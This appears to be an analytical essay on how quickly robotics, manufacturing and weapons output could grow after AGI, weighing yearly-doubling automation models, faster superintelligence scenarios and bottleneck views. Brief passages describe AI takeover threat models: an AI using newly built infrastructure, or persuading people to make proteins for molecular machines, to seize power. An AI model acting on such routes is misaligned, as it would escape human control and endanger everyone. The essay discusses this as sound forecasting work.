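# After AGI, how fast could robotics, manufacturing and weapons advance?

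## What is being claimed, and how speed is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the remote cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. People who expect AGI disagree about how soon robots, factories and weapons would then multiply, and how soon new kinds of them would appear. Some think the output of physical goods would double about once a year. Others expect doublings that eventually take only weeks, and still others expect change about as gradual as the spread of the internet.

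An AI system confined to computers can write, persuade and break into other machines, but to act on the physical world at scale it needs people who carry out its instructions, robots it can steer, or weapons. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that many routes to an AI takeover therefore depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control. Such a takeover becomes possible sooner if that infrastructure grows faster.

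States face a version of the same constraint. A government with the best AI in the world can dominate its rivals only if it turns that lead into more factories and more or better weapons. Cyber attack is a partial exception, since the weapon is itself software. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, as Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. In an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, the same head start means only about 6 per cent more. A fourfold lead may or may not amount to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others even if they resist.

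### AGI, superintelligence and the two explosions

The definition of AGI above is close to Binder's, a system that takes on a task as a skilled contractor would and does it competently at a competitive price. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) defines it as one that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. None of these definitions requires the system to have a body. Because the definitions differ, two forecasters who name different years for AGI may still agree about AI. Binder's condition about price matters a great deal for industry, because a system that matched a good engineer at fifty times the salary would pass many tests of intelligence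 but hardly change how factories get built.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive fields. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the AI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that physical and computational limits would still constrain it, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or rearrange matter with nanobots.

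Observers disagree about how far AI in late 2026 falls short of AGI. OpenAI proclaimed the start of an "AGI era" with a model it released in September, according to International Business Times in *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), but a few weeks earlier Binder had judged current systems "not close to AGI". Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released new flagship models, within ten days of each other in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, but that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. The commentator Zvi writes in *AI #195* that, if trends continue, AI capable of all remote work might or might not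 arrive within a year. Progress may also slow, as Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns, according to an Ars Technica story relayed by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

An intelligence explosion is fast growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Chan and colleagues use the term for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

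An industrial explosion is fast growth in physical output caused by automated factories and robots building more factories and robots. Forethought imagines a set of actuators, spread over many factories, that can together make everything in the set, so no single robot has to copy itself. An actuator is any machine part that moves or acts on the world, from the motor in a robot joint to a crane.

Either explosion could happen without the other. An intelligence explosion can in principle run on better software alone, in existing data centres, and Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. Conversely, Binder's estimate of yearly doubling assumes no superintelligence and no inventions beyond AGI itself. Forethought expects both explosions, with the intelligence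 explosion starting earlier and running faster. The industrial explosion would later supply AI developers with more energy and chips. Part of the reason for the difference in pace is that a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system as soon as it is trained, while a company that has perfected one humanoid robot will need years to make millions.

### From a design to a thing in use

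Claims that AI will "rapidly develop" a technology often don't distinguish between inventing a working design, producing it in quantity, and putting it to use. AI could shorten one of these steps while barely changing how long the others take.

The COVID-19 vaccines show how far the durations can diverge. Moderna settled the genetic sequence of its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. Proving that the vaccines worked took most of the rest of the year. MacAskill notes that the US regulator then held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because its rules require at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Manufacturers spent 2021 raising production from millions of doses to billions. At the end of that year, almost two years after the vaccine was designed, only about one person in ten in low-income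 countries had received a first dose.

A much smarter designer could have saved at most a few days on designing the sequence. Better-planned trials or better-run plants might have saved much more time, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Not every product goes through all of these stages. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of vaccine. Software is more like the virus, since copying a program costs almost nothing. A new fighter aircraft is at the opposite extreme. For weapons of that kind, the last stage is called fielding, which means getting finished weapons to trained forces in useful numbers. A forecast that AI will produce a new weapon "within a year" means little unless the forecaster says whether the weapon will only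 be designed by then or also fielded.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The usual measure of how fast mass production expands is its growth rate or, equivalently, its doubling time, which is how long output takes to double. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years.

Many of the models in this debate use continuous rates, which treat growth as compounding at every instant instead of once a year. At a continuous rate of *g* per year, a quantity reaches e^(*gt*) times its starting size after *t* years, so it doubles every 0.693/*g* years. A continuous rate of 0.69 a year therefore means annual growth of about 100 per cent, not 69 per cent. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which sets out the model behind Binder's essay, states its results as continuous rates. One of them is 0.788 a year, which means doubling in about ten and a half months.

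| Growth per year | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 12% | 0.12 | 6 years | 3.2 times |
| 41% | 0.35 | 2 years | 32 times |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year | about 1,000 times |
| 300% | 1.39 | 6 months | about 1 million times |

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in output over a decade. Doubling every year multiplies output about 1,000 times in ten years, while doubling every two years multiplies it 32 times. The world's stock of robots is now growing at roughly the rate in the six-year row, based on Forethought's figure for its most recent doubling.

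It also matters what is doubling. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought wrote in 2025. Ten doublings from that base come to about 100 million, or one for every eighty people alive, so robot numbers could double every year for most of a decade before humanoids did a large share of the world's physical work. Binder uses the physical output of the whole economy (tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours of electricity) instead of gross domestic product, because the prices used to calculate GDP would collapse once machines made everything. His yearly doubling is a von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Growth would start more slowly in practice, because people consume some of what the economy makes and someone has to build the first robots.

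Invention is measured in yet another way. MacAskill's "century in a decade" means a hundred years of technological progress, at the pace of the last century, within ten years. That is a tenfold speed-up in discovery, but we can't work out the number of factories from that alone.

Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. Several of the more dramatic scenarios assume faster growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks because producers learn to make robots more cheaply as they make more of them. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the formula gives infinite output after two years. Ord, who analyses curves of this kind for AI research, treats the infinity as a sign that some limit must take over before then. He shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, and that it can become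 infinite only if the *generation time*, the time needed to go once round the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. His mathematics concerns AI that improves AI, but the point seems to carry over to industry, where each loop includes building a plant and filling it with machines.

### Three views

The *automation view* is that replacing human labour with existing kinds of machine is enough to make physical output double roughly every year. Binder holds this view and allows several years for the initial build-out. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* lists others who also estimate a doubling time of about a year under full automation, including Hanson, Trammell and Korinek, and Epoch AI.

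On the *new-technology view*, superintelligence would invent means of production or weapons that make change far faster than that. MacAskill thinks that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress is likely to take less than a decade. He also thinks industrial output could double in days or weeks at peak growth. Forethought gives the same peak figure, based on machines that build at the atomic scale, but puts the first robot doublings at about a year each. Its forecast therefore fits the automation view at the start and the new-technology view by the end.

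The *bottleneck view* is that physical, economic and institutional limits would make change take many years or decades. Narayanan and Kapoor are its best-known proponents. As Genewein and colleagues summarise their view, AI might be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. Among economists, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 1 per cent in total to US GDP over ten years. Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of essential tasks, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

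These timescales start from different points. Binder's yearly doubling describes an economy that has already automated its labour, and MacAskill's decade begins soon after AI reaches parity with human researchers, while economists who forecast small gains mostly start from the present. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* treats the standard forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, and grants that this prediction may be right. Jones and Tonetti's argument is harder to interpret this way, because in their model a few slow tasks are enough to hold back an economy that has automated nearly everything else.

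## The case that automation alone would double output about every year

Factories can make steel, motors and parts for more factories, but not the workers to run them. This limits how much is worth building. If a country doubled its factories without adding workers, it would have half as many workers per machine, and much of the new equipment would stand idle. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, as Binder notes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

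On the automation view, if robots and AI systems did all of this work, workers would become one more manufactured product. Owners could put most of their output into more factories, power stations and robots, then do the same a year later with the larger stock. Economists usually hold that rich countries need new ideas to keep growing. Binder replies that this is true only while nobody can manufacture the workforce, because an economy that builds its own workers can grow by making more of the same things.

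### How the argument developed

The economist Robin Hanson published an early formal version of this argument in 2001, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his model, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, which makes people in other jobs more productive and raises their wages. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. With deliberately conservative settings, growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to about 40 per cent, so output doubles about every two years. *Next Big Thing*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, relays Hanson's argument that simple growth models allow output to double in a month or a week once machines can multiply as fast as the economy needs them.

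The range is so wide because the theory does not specify how many machines one machine can build in a year. This number is *A* in a simple equation for output, *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, from Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is human labour and *B* is labour's productivity. If owners reinvest a fraction *s* of output and machines wear out at rate *d*, the stock grows at a rate of *sA* − *d*. Suppose each machine can build one copy of itself a year and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. If all output is reinvested, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 90% a year and doubles in about nine months. If half is reinvested, it doubles in about 21 months.

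Their review of the economic literature also distinguishes automating production from automating research, which people often conflate. Automating production alone raises growth dramatically in almost every model they examine, while automating research alone may or may not, because good ideas could get harder to find faster than machines can speed up the search.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, tried to estimate the missing number from market prices. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he points out that an AI chip with roughly the raw computing power of a human brain costs about $30,000, which a skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000 and could each replace several factory workers if their control software were good enough. The best solar panels take less than a year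 to generate as much energy as was used to make them. He thinks the whole machine economy could eventually double in well under a year, although he is counting on large improvements in technology as well as on automation.

### Forethought's stages and its one-year estimate

In their 2025 Forethought analysis, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin before robots work well. In their first stage, AI directs human labour. Manual workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems use the recordings to advise each worker in real time, improve how whole factories run and coordinate large projects. Fully autonomous robot factories come second, and machines that build at the atomic scale come last.

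The gain from the first stage is the product of three rough factors. Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. Better management triples output, which matches the gap between top and average firms. People who lose office jobs and take up manual work double it again. Together these factors multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

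That would be a one-off rise in output, and it looks too large for existing factories. Twice as many people working twice as well would still need machines to work with, and top firms probably owe some of their lead to better equipment. Binder's model, described below, suggests that running every US plant 168 hours a week, without stopping for maintenance, would only about double the output of the same equipment. A tenfold rise would therefore need many new factories and much new equipment, which take time to build.

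For the second stage, Forethought estimates how fast robots would double if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies and physical technology stayed as it is. One method divides the value of manufacturing's physical capital by manufacturers' annual output. The analysis gives the 2022 figures, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), as $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of output, but they make sense only in trillions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites BEA data showing about $27 trillion of private plant and equipment in the United States, and Trammell and Korinek give US GDP in 2024 as $29 trillion. If the manufacturing figures were in billions, manufacturing would make up about one ten-thousandth of the economy instead of about a tenth. The error doesn't affect the ratio of capital to output, which is about two years.

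Forethought then raises its two-year estimate because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the figure leaves out the cost of human labour. But automated factories could run day and night, and clever AI management might cut the time by a factor of two to four, so the final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less. The gain from AI management is a guess, and without it the estimate would stay nearer to two years.

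The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought estimates a doubling time of one to two years rather than five months, for reasons that apply to all such calculations. It then lowers this to a year or less because it expects AI to remove the cost of human planning and design.

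The authors call this a rough research note. They put the initial doubling time at about a year in one passage and at "a few years" in another. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each went through a period of doubling about every two years, so factories run by people can already come fairly close to this pace for a single product. Doubling everything at once is harder, because a booming industry normally draws labour, steel and machinery away from the rest of the economy.

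### From input-output tables to a growth rate

Forethought's first method treats manufacturing as a single industry, which leaves out how industries depend on each other. A car plant needs steel, the steel mill needs electricity and the power station needs turbines, and each of these industries has its own stock of equipment. Input-output tables record these links. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. He was off by only a couple of percentage points. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assembles the answers into a table of about 400 industries. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and machines.

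Binder uses these tables to work out how fast the whole system could copy itself. The calculation needs three things:

- *x* is the list of what each industry produces in a year.
- *A* is a grid of recipes. One entry, for example, gives the dollars' worth of steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. Here *A* also includes the goods that replace worn-out equipment.
- *B* is a grid of capital needs. It gives the buildings and machines that an industry must already own for each dollar of yearly output.

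Subtracting what industries use up, *Ax*, from what they make, *x*, leaves the surplus. If the economy grows at a continuous rate *g* and nobody consumes anything, the whole surplus goes into new capital, and the amount of new capital required is *gBx*. This gives the balance

(*I* − *A*)*x* = *gBx*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* as it is. For a normal economy, only one value of *g* lets every industry grow in step with positive output. That value is the von Neumann growth rate.

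An invented economy with two products shows how this works.

| | Per unit of machines made | Per unit of materials made |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Materials used up | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Machines needed as capital | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Suppose the economy makes 100 units of machines a year. This takes 30 units of materials, and producing materials uses another 7.5, for a total of 37.5. Making the machines uses up 10 units of machines and making the materials uses up 3.75, which leaves 86.25 to add to the stock. This production requires a stock of 0.8 × 100 + 1.2 × 37.5 = 125 units. The growth rate is therefore 86.25 ÷ 125 = 0.69, and output doubles in a year.

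If each new machine takes half a year to install, a machine that builders start today will go into service in an economy that is already e^(0.5*g*) times larger, so they must start e^(0.5*g*) times as many machines to keep up. The balance becomes *g* × e^(0.5*g*) = 0.69, which gives *g* = 0.53 and a doubling time of 1.3 years. The delay adds less than four months to the doubling time, partly because a slower-growing economy expands less during the wait. Consumption has a larger effect in this example. If people consume half of the surplus, the growth rate without any delay halves to 0.345 and doubling takes two years.

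### What the US data give

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to the American tables and adds the obstacles one at a time. The table below converts its growth rates to doubling times in years. In the first column, plants run as they do now. In the second, they are staffed around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, and in the third, they run all week without stopping.

| What the calculation includes | As now | Emergency | No stops |
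|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Building delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots can do maintenance faster than human shifts can, but machines still need to cool and tools still wear out. In that case, output would double in about 9 to 14 months if owners reinvested everything, and in one to two years if they didn't. "About every year" fits the first range but is slightly too fast for the second.

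The result is similar in other countries. A coarser version of the calculation, which assumes free labour and today's working hours, gives doubling times from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 years for Germany, with the United States at 1.3 years. Binder excludes Ireland and Britain because their data are unreliable.

The cost of robots and computing has a small effect in the table because Binder assumes that both will be cheap. He prices a robot body at $30,000. For computing, he uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations per second, which would let one $425,000 server, with its share of the data centre, replace more than a hundred workers. Plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time under emergency staffing rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Growth would still be fast, but Binder understates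 the change when he writes in his August 2026 essay that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference.

### Why a six-week payback is not a six-week doubling

A $30,000 robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour, around the clock, does about $260,000 worth of work a year, enough to repay its price in six weeks. Three things would keep the number of robots from doubling that quickly.

Robots are a small part of what a growing economy has to build. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, while construction makes up 19.5 per cent and machinery 17.1 per cent. A robot can assemble another robot only if it has a factory to work in, and that factory needs presses, steel and electricity. Even free robots would shorten the doubling time by only about a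 month, because the economy would still have to reproduce all this other equipment.

The $30,000 price also assumes that the maker spreads the cost of its factory over many years of sales. Forethought gives the example of a plant whose owner normally recovers its cost over ten years. For robot numbers to double in one year, the owner has to recover that cost in one year, so the plant adds ten times as much to the price of each robot. Shulman makes the same point about chips. TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. Even with no other expenses, it could not have bought a second set of factories with one year's revenue.

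Lastly, the wage of $30 an hour reflects today's shortage of workers. Once robots were plentiful, an extra one would earn much less than $260,000, and its earnings would depend on how much machinery it had to operate. The short payback is good evidence that investors would rush to build the first robots, but it is little evidence of how fast the whole economy could double.

### Minerals, fuel and land

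Rapid growth would push miners towards poorer deposits. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines means mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent, and halving the grade means digging and crushing twice as much rock. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much equipment if the economy doubled in size and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold.

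Worsening ores hardly slow the economy, because mining metals takes up so little of it. Iron, the metal that a growing economy needs most, is abundant at nearly constant grades, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Overall, worse ores would take only about 0.02 off a growth rate of 0.79. A few rarer materials, such as the dysprosium in high-temperature magnets, could cause more trouble, but they have substitutes, though these perform less well.

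Oil is a harder limit. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover roughly another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's by current methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that an economy five times today's size would need more oil than remains. Natural gas would last much longer. There is enough coal in the ground that supply wouldn't be a limit, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

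An economy that gave up fossil fuels would have to build more equipment for each unit of energy. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage at the costs projected for 2030, the doubling time under emergency staffing rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years, not counting delays or consumption. With nuclear power, it rises to 1.4 years. Both are longer than the 1.0 years in the table above, where Binder allows for more expensive energy by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need. Four hours of storage would not power factories through the night, so a fully solar economy would need more batteries or would have to stop work after dark. For growth beyond the first few doublings, 1.5 to 2 years therefore seems a better central estimate than one year, unless energy technology improves faster than projected.

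A more general concern is that land and other natural resources are in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek show that if output depends even slightly on such a resource, adding machines without technical progress eventually stops producing growth. How soon this happens depends on the resource's share of the economy, which they put below 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, output per machine falls in proportion to *K*^(−0.05) as the stock *K* grows. After ten doublings, with a thousand times as many machines, each would still produce about 70 per cent as much as at the start. Long-run growth therefore needs new technology, but the fixed supply of land alone would not prevent the early doublings.

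### How much people would reinvest

Nobody expects people to reinvest everything, and the savings rate is the only major number in the calculation that doesn't come from production data.

Economists often model the choice with an imaginary planner who weighs consumption now against more consumption later. The economy then grows at (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*, where *g* is the von Neumann rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. Published estimates of *η* run from about 1 to 2. If people discount the future only slightly, they reinvest nearly everything when *η* is 1 and about half when it is 2. Binder calculates that if an economy reinvests half its output, both the economy and the flow of goods to households would double every 20 months.

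He thinks competition would probably push countries to reinvest more than half. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. A government that feared its rival would notice this. But people who expected a catastrophe or an expropriation might prefer to spend their wealth while they could, and in the formula growth falls as *ρ* rises.

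A lack of demand would not hold back the early doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But people might not be able to pay for these goods, because the owners of the machines would receive nearly all the income.

### Getting there from today's economy

All the rates so far are for an economy already organised for growth. Today's economy has too many shops, offices and consumer goods for that purpose and too few machine tools. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of US output but would need to make up 17 per cent, so the first years of automation would go largely into correcting this imbalance.

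A simplified calculation shows why this stage takes years but is unlikely to take decades. Suppose investors divert a fraction *f* of GDP, *Y*, each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and so grows at a rate *g* even without new investment. The sector's capital *K* then grows by *gK* + *fY* a year, reaching (*fY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1) after *t* years. Diverting 13 per cent of GDP, about the share that private investors in the US now spend on physical capital, doubles total output in roughly five years. Diverting only a thousandth of GDP still doubles it in about twelve, because exponential growth soon makes up for a small start.

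Binder also models the transition with the 2017 tables, simplified to 71 industries. An imaginary planner sets investment in every industry to get the fastest long-run growth without letting household consumption fall. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

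The timing depends on how much the economy reinvests and how long new capital takes to come into use. If the economy reinvests half of GDP and the delay is half a year, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If it reinvests 30 per cent and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

Energy is the slowest of the important industries to grow, for two reasons. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is little other activity to redirect towards it, and power generation needs an unusually large stock of equipment for each dollar of output. Machine tool output, by contrast, can double within months because so few factories make machine tools today. Since every other industry uses electricity, energy is probably the best single measure of the size of the physical economy. Scrapping unneeded buildings for their parts would save a few months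 at most, because most buildings are homes and other structures that people still use or that would make poor factories.

This slow start greatly reduces growth over the first decade. If the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 2.3 years and later ones about two years each, output after ten years is about 13 times today's, compared with about a thousand times if it doubled every year. A 13-fold rise in a decade would still be unlike anything in economic history, but a rival power or a regulator would see several years of growth before the economy first doubled.

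### How far the argument can be trusted

The calculation assumes full automation of the industries that make capital goods, including construction, mining and repairs. Whether AGI could run robots well enough to do this work is an engineering question that can't be settled with input-output tables. Binder argues that partial automation could still raise production greatly. If people had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Trammell and Korinek's equations give the same limit when no task can substitute for any other. However, the twentyfold figure assumes that displaced workers, such as lorry drivers, can do the remaining task, which may be servicing chip-making equipment.

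Each industry in the model also needs its inputs in fixed proportions. This makes the estimate cautious in one respect, because real firms would switch away from scarce materials and redesign processes that suit human hands. But the estimate could also be too high, because the tables average over everything in an industry. A specialised component that only two companies in the world know how to make is counted within a category such as "electronics". Makers of chips and precision parts may be unable to double their output in a year at any price. If so, the whole economy could grow more slowly than calculated until they caught up or other firms found ways to do without their products.

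The use of American methods from 2017 has similarly mixed effects. Those methods developed around human wages and shifts, and an economy of robots could surely do better. But the model treats the United States as closed to trade, although its factories depend on imported machines and components. The model also assumes a planner with perfect foresight, whereas real investors would hesitate, overbuild and wait for permits. Binder concedes that investors may initially take time to redirect their capital, but his figures leave out this delay.

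Because of these assumptions, the result works better as a measure of what is physically possible than as a forecast. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion could happen but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the von Neumann rate is by definition a maximum and the tables don't cover whether governments would allow such growth. Binder argues that a country that refused would soon fall behind one that agreed, so "someone would say yes". This argument about politics is reasonable but lacks the precision of the growth rates.

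The tables do rule out one common reason for expecting slow growth, which is that existing machinery takes decades to reproduce itself. Someone who accepts full automation and still expects growth of 3 per cent a year needs a different reason.

Few of the people who make the argument attach a probability to it. Trammell and Korinek decline to give one. Shulman has a faster and more technologically advanced transition in mind, and thinks it "more likely than not" that this will at least clearly begin within 20 years. Davidson was more cautious in an earlier report for Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker where Binder works. He put the chance of explosive growth (at least 30 per cent a year) at more than one in three if developers build human-level AI, and at 10 per cent or more for this century overall. He also gave at least a 25 per cent chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling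 only about every 50 years.

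## The case that superintelligence would find much faster routes

The estimate of one doubling a year assumes that factories keep using today's methods. Binder argues that they won't for long. After output had doubled a few times, there would be far more AI minds than people, and their inventions would change production all over again.

On the new-technology view, present methods are probably not the fastest that physics allows, because people developed them over about two centuries to suit human hands and human wages. Some bacteria can copy themselves in about an hour from little more than sugar and salts. If a superintelligence closed even a small part of the gap in growth speed between a steelworks and a bacterium, industry would double in much less than a year.

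### How fast supporters of this view expect change to be

In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output doubling every week. At that rate, a country that started eight weeks behind an otherwise equal rival would have 1/256 of the rival's output.

Benjamin Todd writes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that companies make perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, at about $100,000 each. A commenter on his post guessed that production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. That 100,000-fold rise would take nearly 17 doublings, one about every three weeks.

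The commenter starts from the Second World War, when output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in a year or two and then roughly doubled each year. People who wanted humanoid robots as badly as people then wanted aircraft might increase output tenfold every year and reach a billion robots a year within five years. A superintelligence could learn from everything that carmakers and robot firms had recorded, then spend a week writing a plan to refit existing factories. Six months later, those factories would be making robots at a rate of a million a year. The commenter also cites SpaceX, which seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, as evidence that bottlenecks slow good managers less than bad ones.

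The plan still leaves a thousandfold rise for the second six months, and the wartime record doesn't support even the human case for five years running. The difficulty is making enough factories and specialised parts, not finding raw materials. A billion robots of 60 kg each would weigh less than half as much as the cars the world makes in a year. Other forecasters are far more cautious. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* extends current trends to about 75 million humanoids by 2031 and calls even that speculative. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion practical robots.

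Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, agrees that bodies and infrastructure become the main bottleneck once AGI exists in data centres. In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he forecasts that the economy will transform rapidly and radically to overcome it, and that competition between the United States and China will override normal caution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doesn't expect an industrial boom. In a discussion with other researchers, he said he mainly expected growth of about 5 per cent a year until everyone dies within seconds, with no period of 3,000 per cent growth in between. On this view, there would be no warning in economic statistics. In his best-known illustration, an AI without any factories persuades people to make some proteins for it, uses these to build the first molecular machines, and has those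 machines build better ones.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares defend this kind of confidence with an analogy to chess in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. The analogy supports the claim that a superintelligence would find the fastest route available, but it doesn't show how fast that route is. A chess program is also given all the rules and can be trained inside a computer, whereas the designer of a molecular machine may have to wait for experiments.

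### Learning curves and shrinking doubling times

The simplest argument for acceleration relies on learning curves and needs no exotic technology. A learning curve is the regular fall in unit cost each time an industry's cumulative production, the total it has ever made, doubles. Todd gives a fall of 20 per cent per doubling for solar energy and 5 to 40 per cent for other industries. At 20 per cent, cost halves after about three doublings.

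Now suppose that the machine time an automated economy needs to copy itself halves after every third doubling of output, so that the doubling time halves too. If the first doubling takes a year, the first three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. Output has then grown 512-fold in 5.25 years, and the tenth doubling takes about six weeks.

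The outcome depends heavily on how quickly cost falls:

| Doublings needed to halve cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Time for nine doublings | Time for the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 21% | 5.25 years | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 13% | 7 years | 6 months |

If cost fell gradually instead of in steps, the nine doublings in the middle row would take 4.2 years. At the bottom of Todd's range, where each doubling cuts cost by only 5 per cent, the tenth doubling would still take more than seven months.

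A long run of falling costs is believable for a single new product, but less so for an entire economy. If each doubling of cumulative production cut costs by 20 per cent, seventeen doublings would bring a $100,000 humanoid robot down to about $2,300, which is still more per kilogram than a typical car costs.

One problem is that old industries such as steel and cement would move along their learning curves much more slowly than humanoids, because they have already produced so much. An industry that has long grown by 3 per cent a year has made about 33 times its current annual output over its history. If its output started to double every year, cumulative production would take more than four years to double, and by then annual output would have grown about 24-fold. A growing economy also needs far more steel and cement than humanoids.

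Learning curves also measure cost, while the doubling time depends on how much equipment each unit of output requires, which can rise as costs fall. American manufacturers have cut costs enormously since 1947, but they did so by replacing workers with machinery, so each unit of output now requires more equipment. Binder finds that the maximum growth rate their methods would allow if labour were free has more than halved over that period. With robots, labour would be cheap and equipment scarce, so manufacturers would have an incentive to save equipment instead, but nobody has measured a learning curve under those conditions.

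Finally, some processes already use close to the least energy physically possible. Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the method, and the best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice that. Decades of engineering have barely changed this ratio. Energy per kilogram therefore can't halve three times, as the middle row of the table would require. An economy could still grow faster if it used less metal, or less equipment to process each kilogram.

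### Leaner and older production methods

In the third part of his series on the industrial explosion, Binder estimates how much could be gained without new technology. From the methods that factories use now or have used before, he chooses the ones that suit an economy with cheap robots and scarce equipment.

The change Binder is most confident about is removing what only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs in lorries. AI could also bring average factories closer to the best. A plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 per cent more than the average one from the same inputs, and he assumes that better management could close about a third of the gap.

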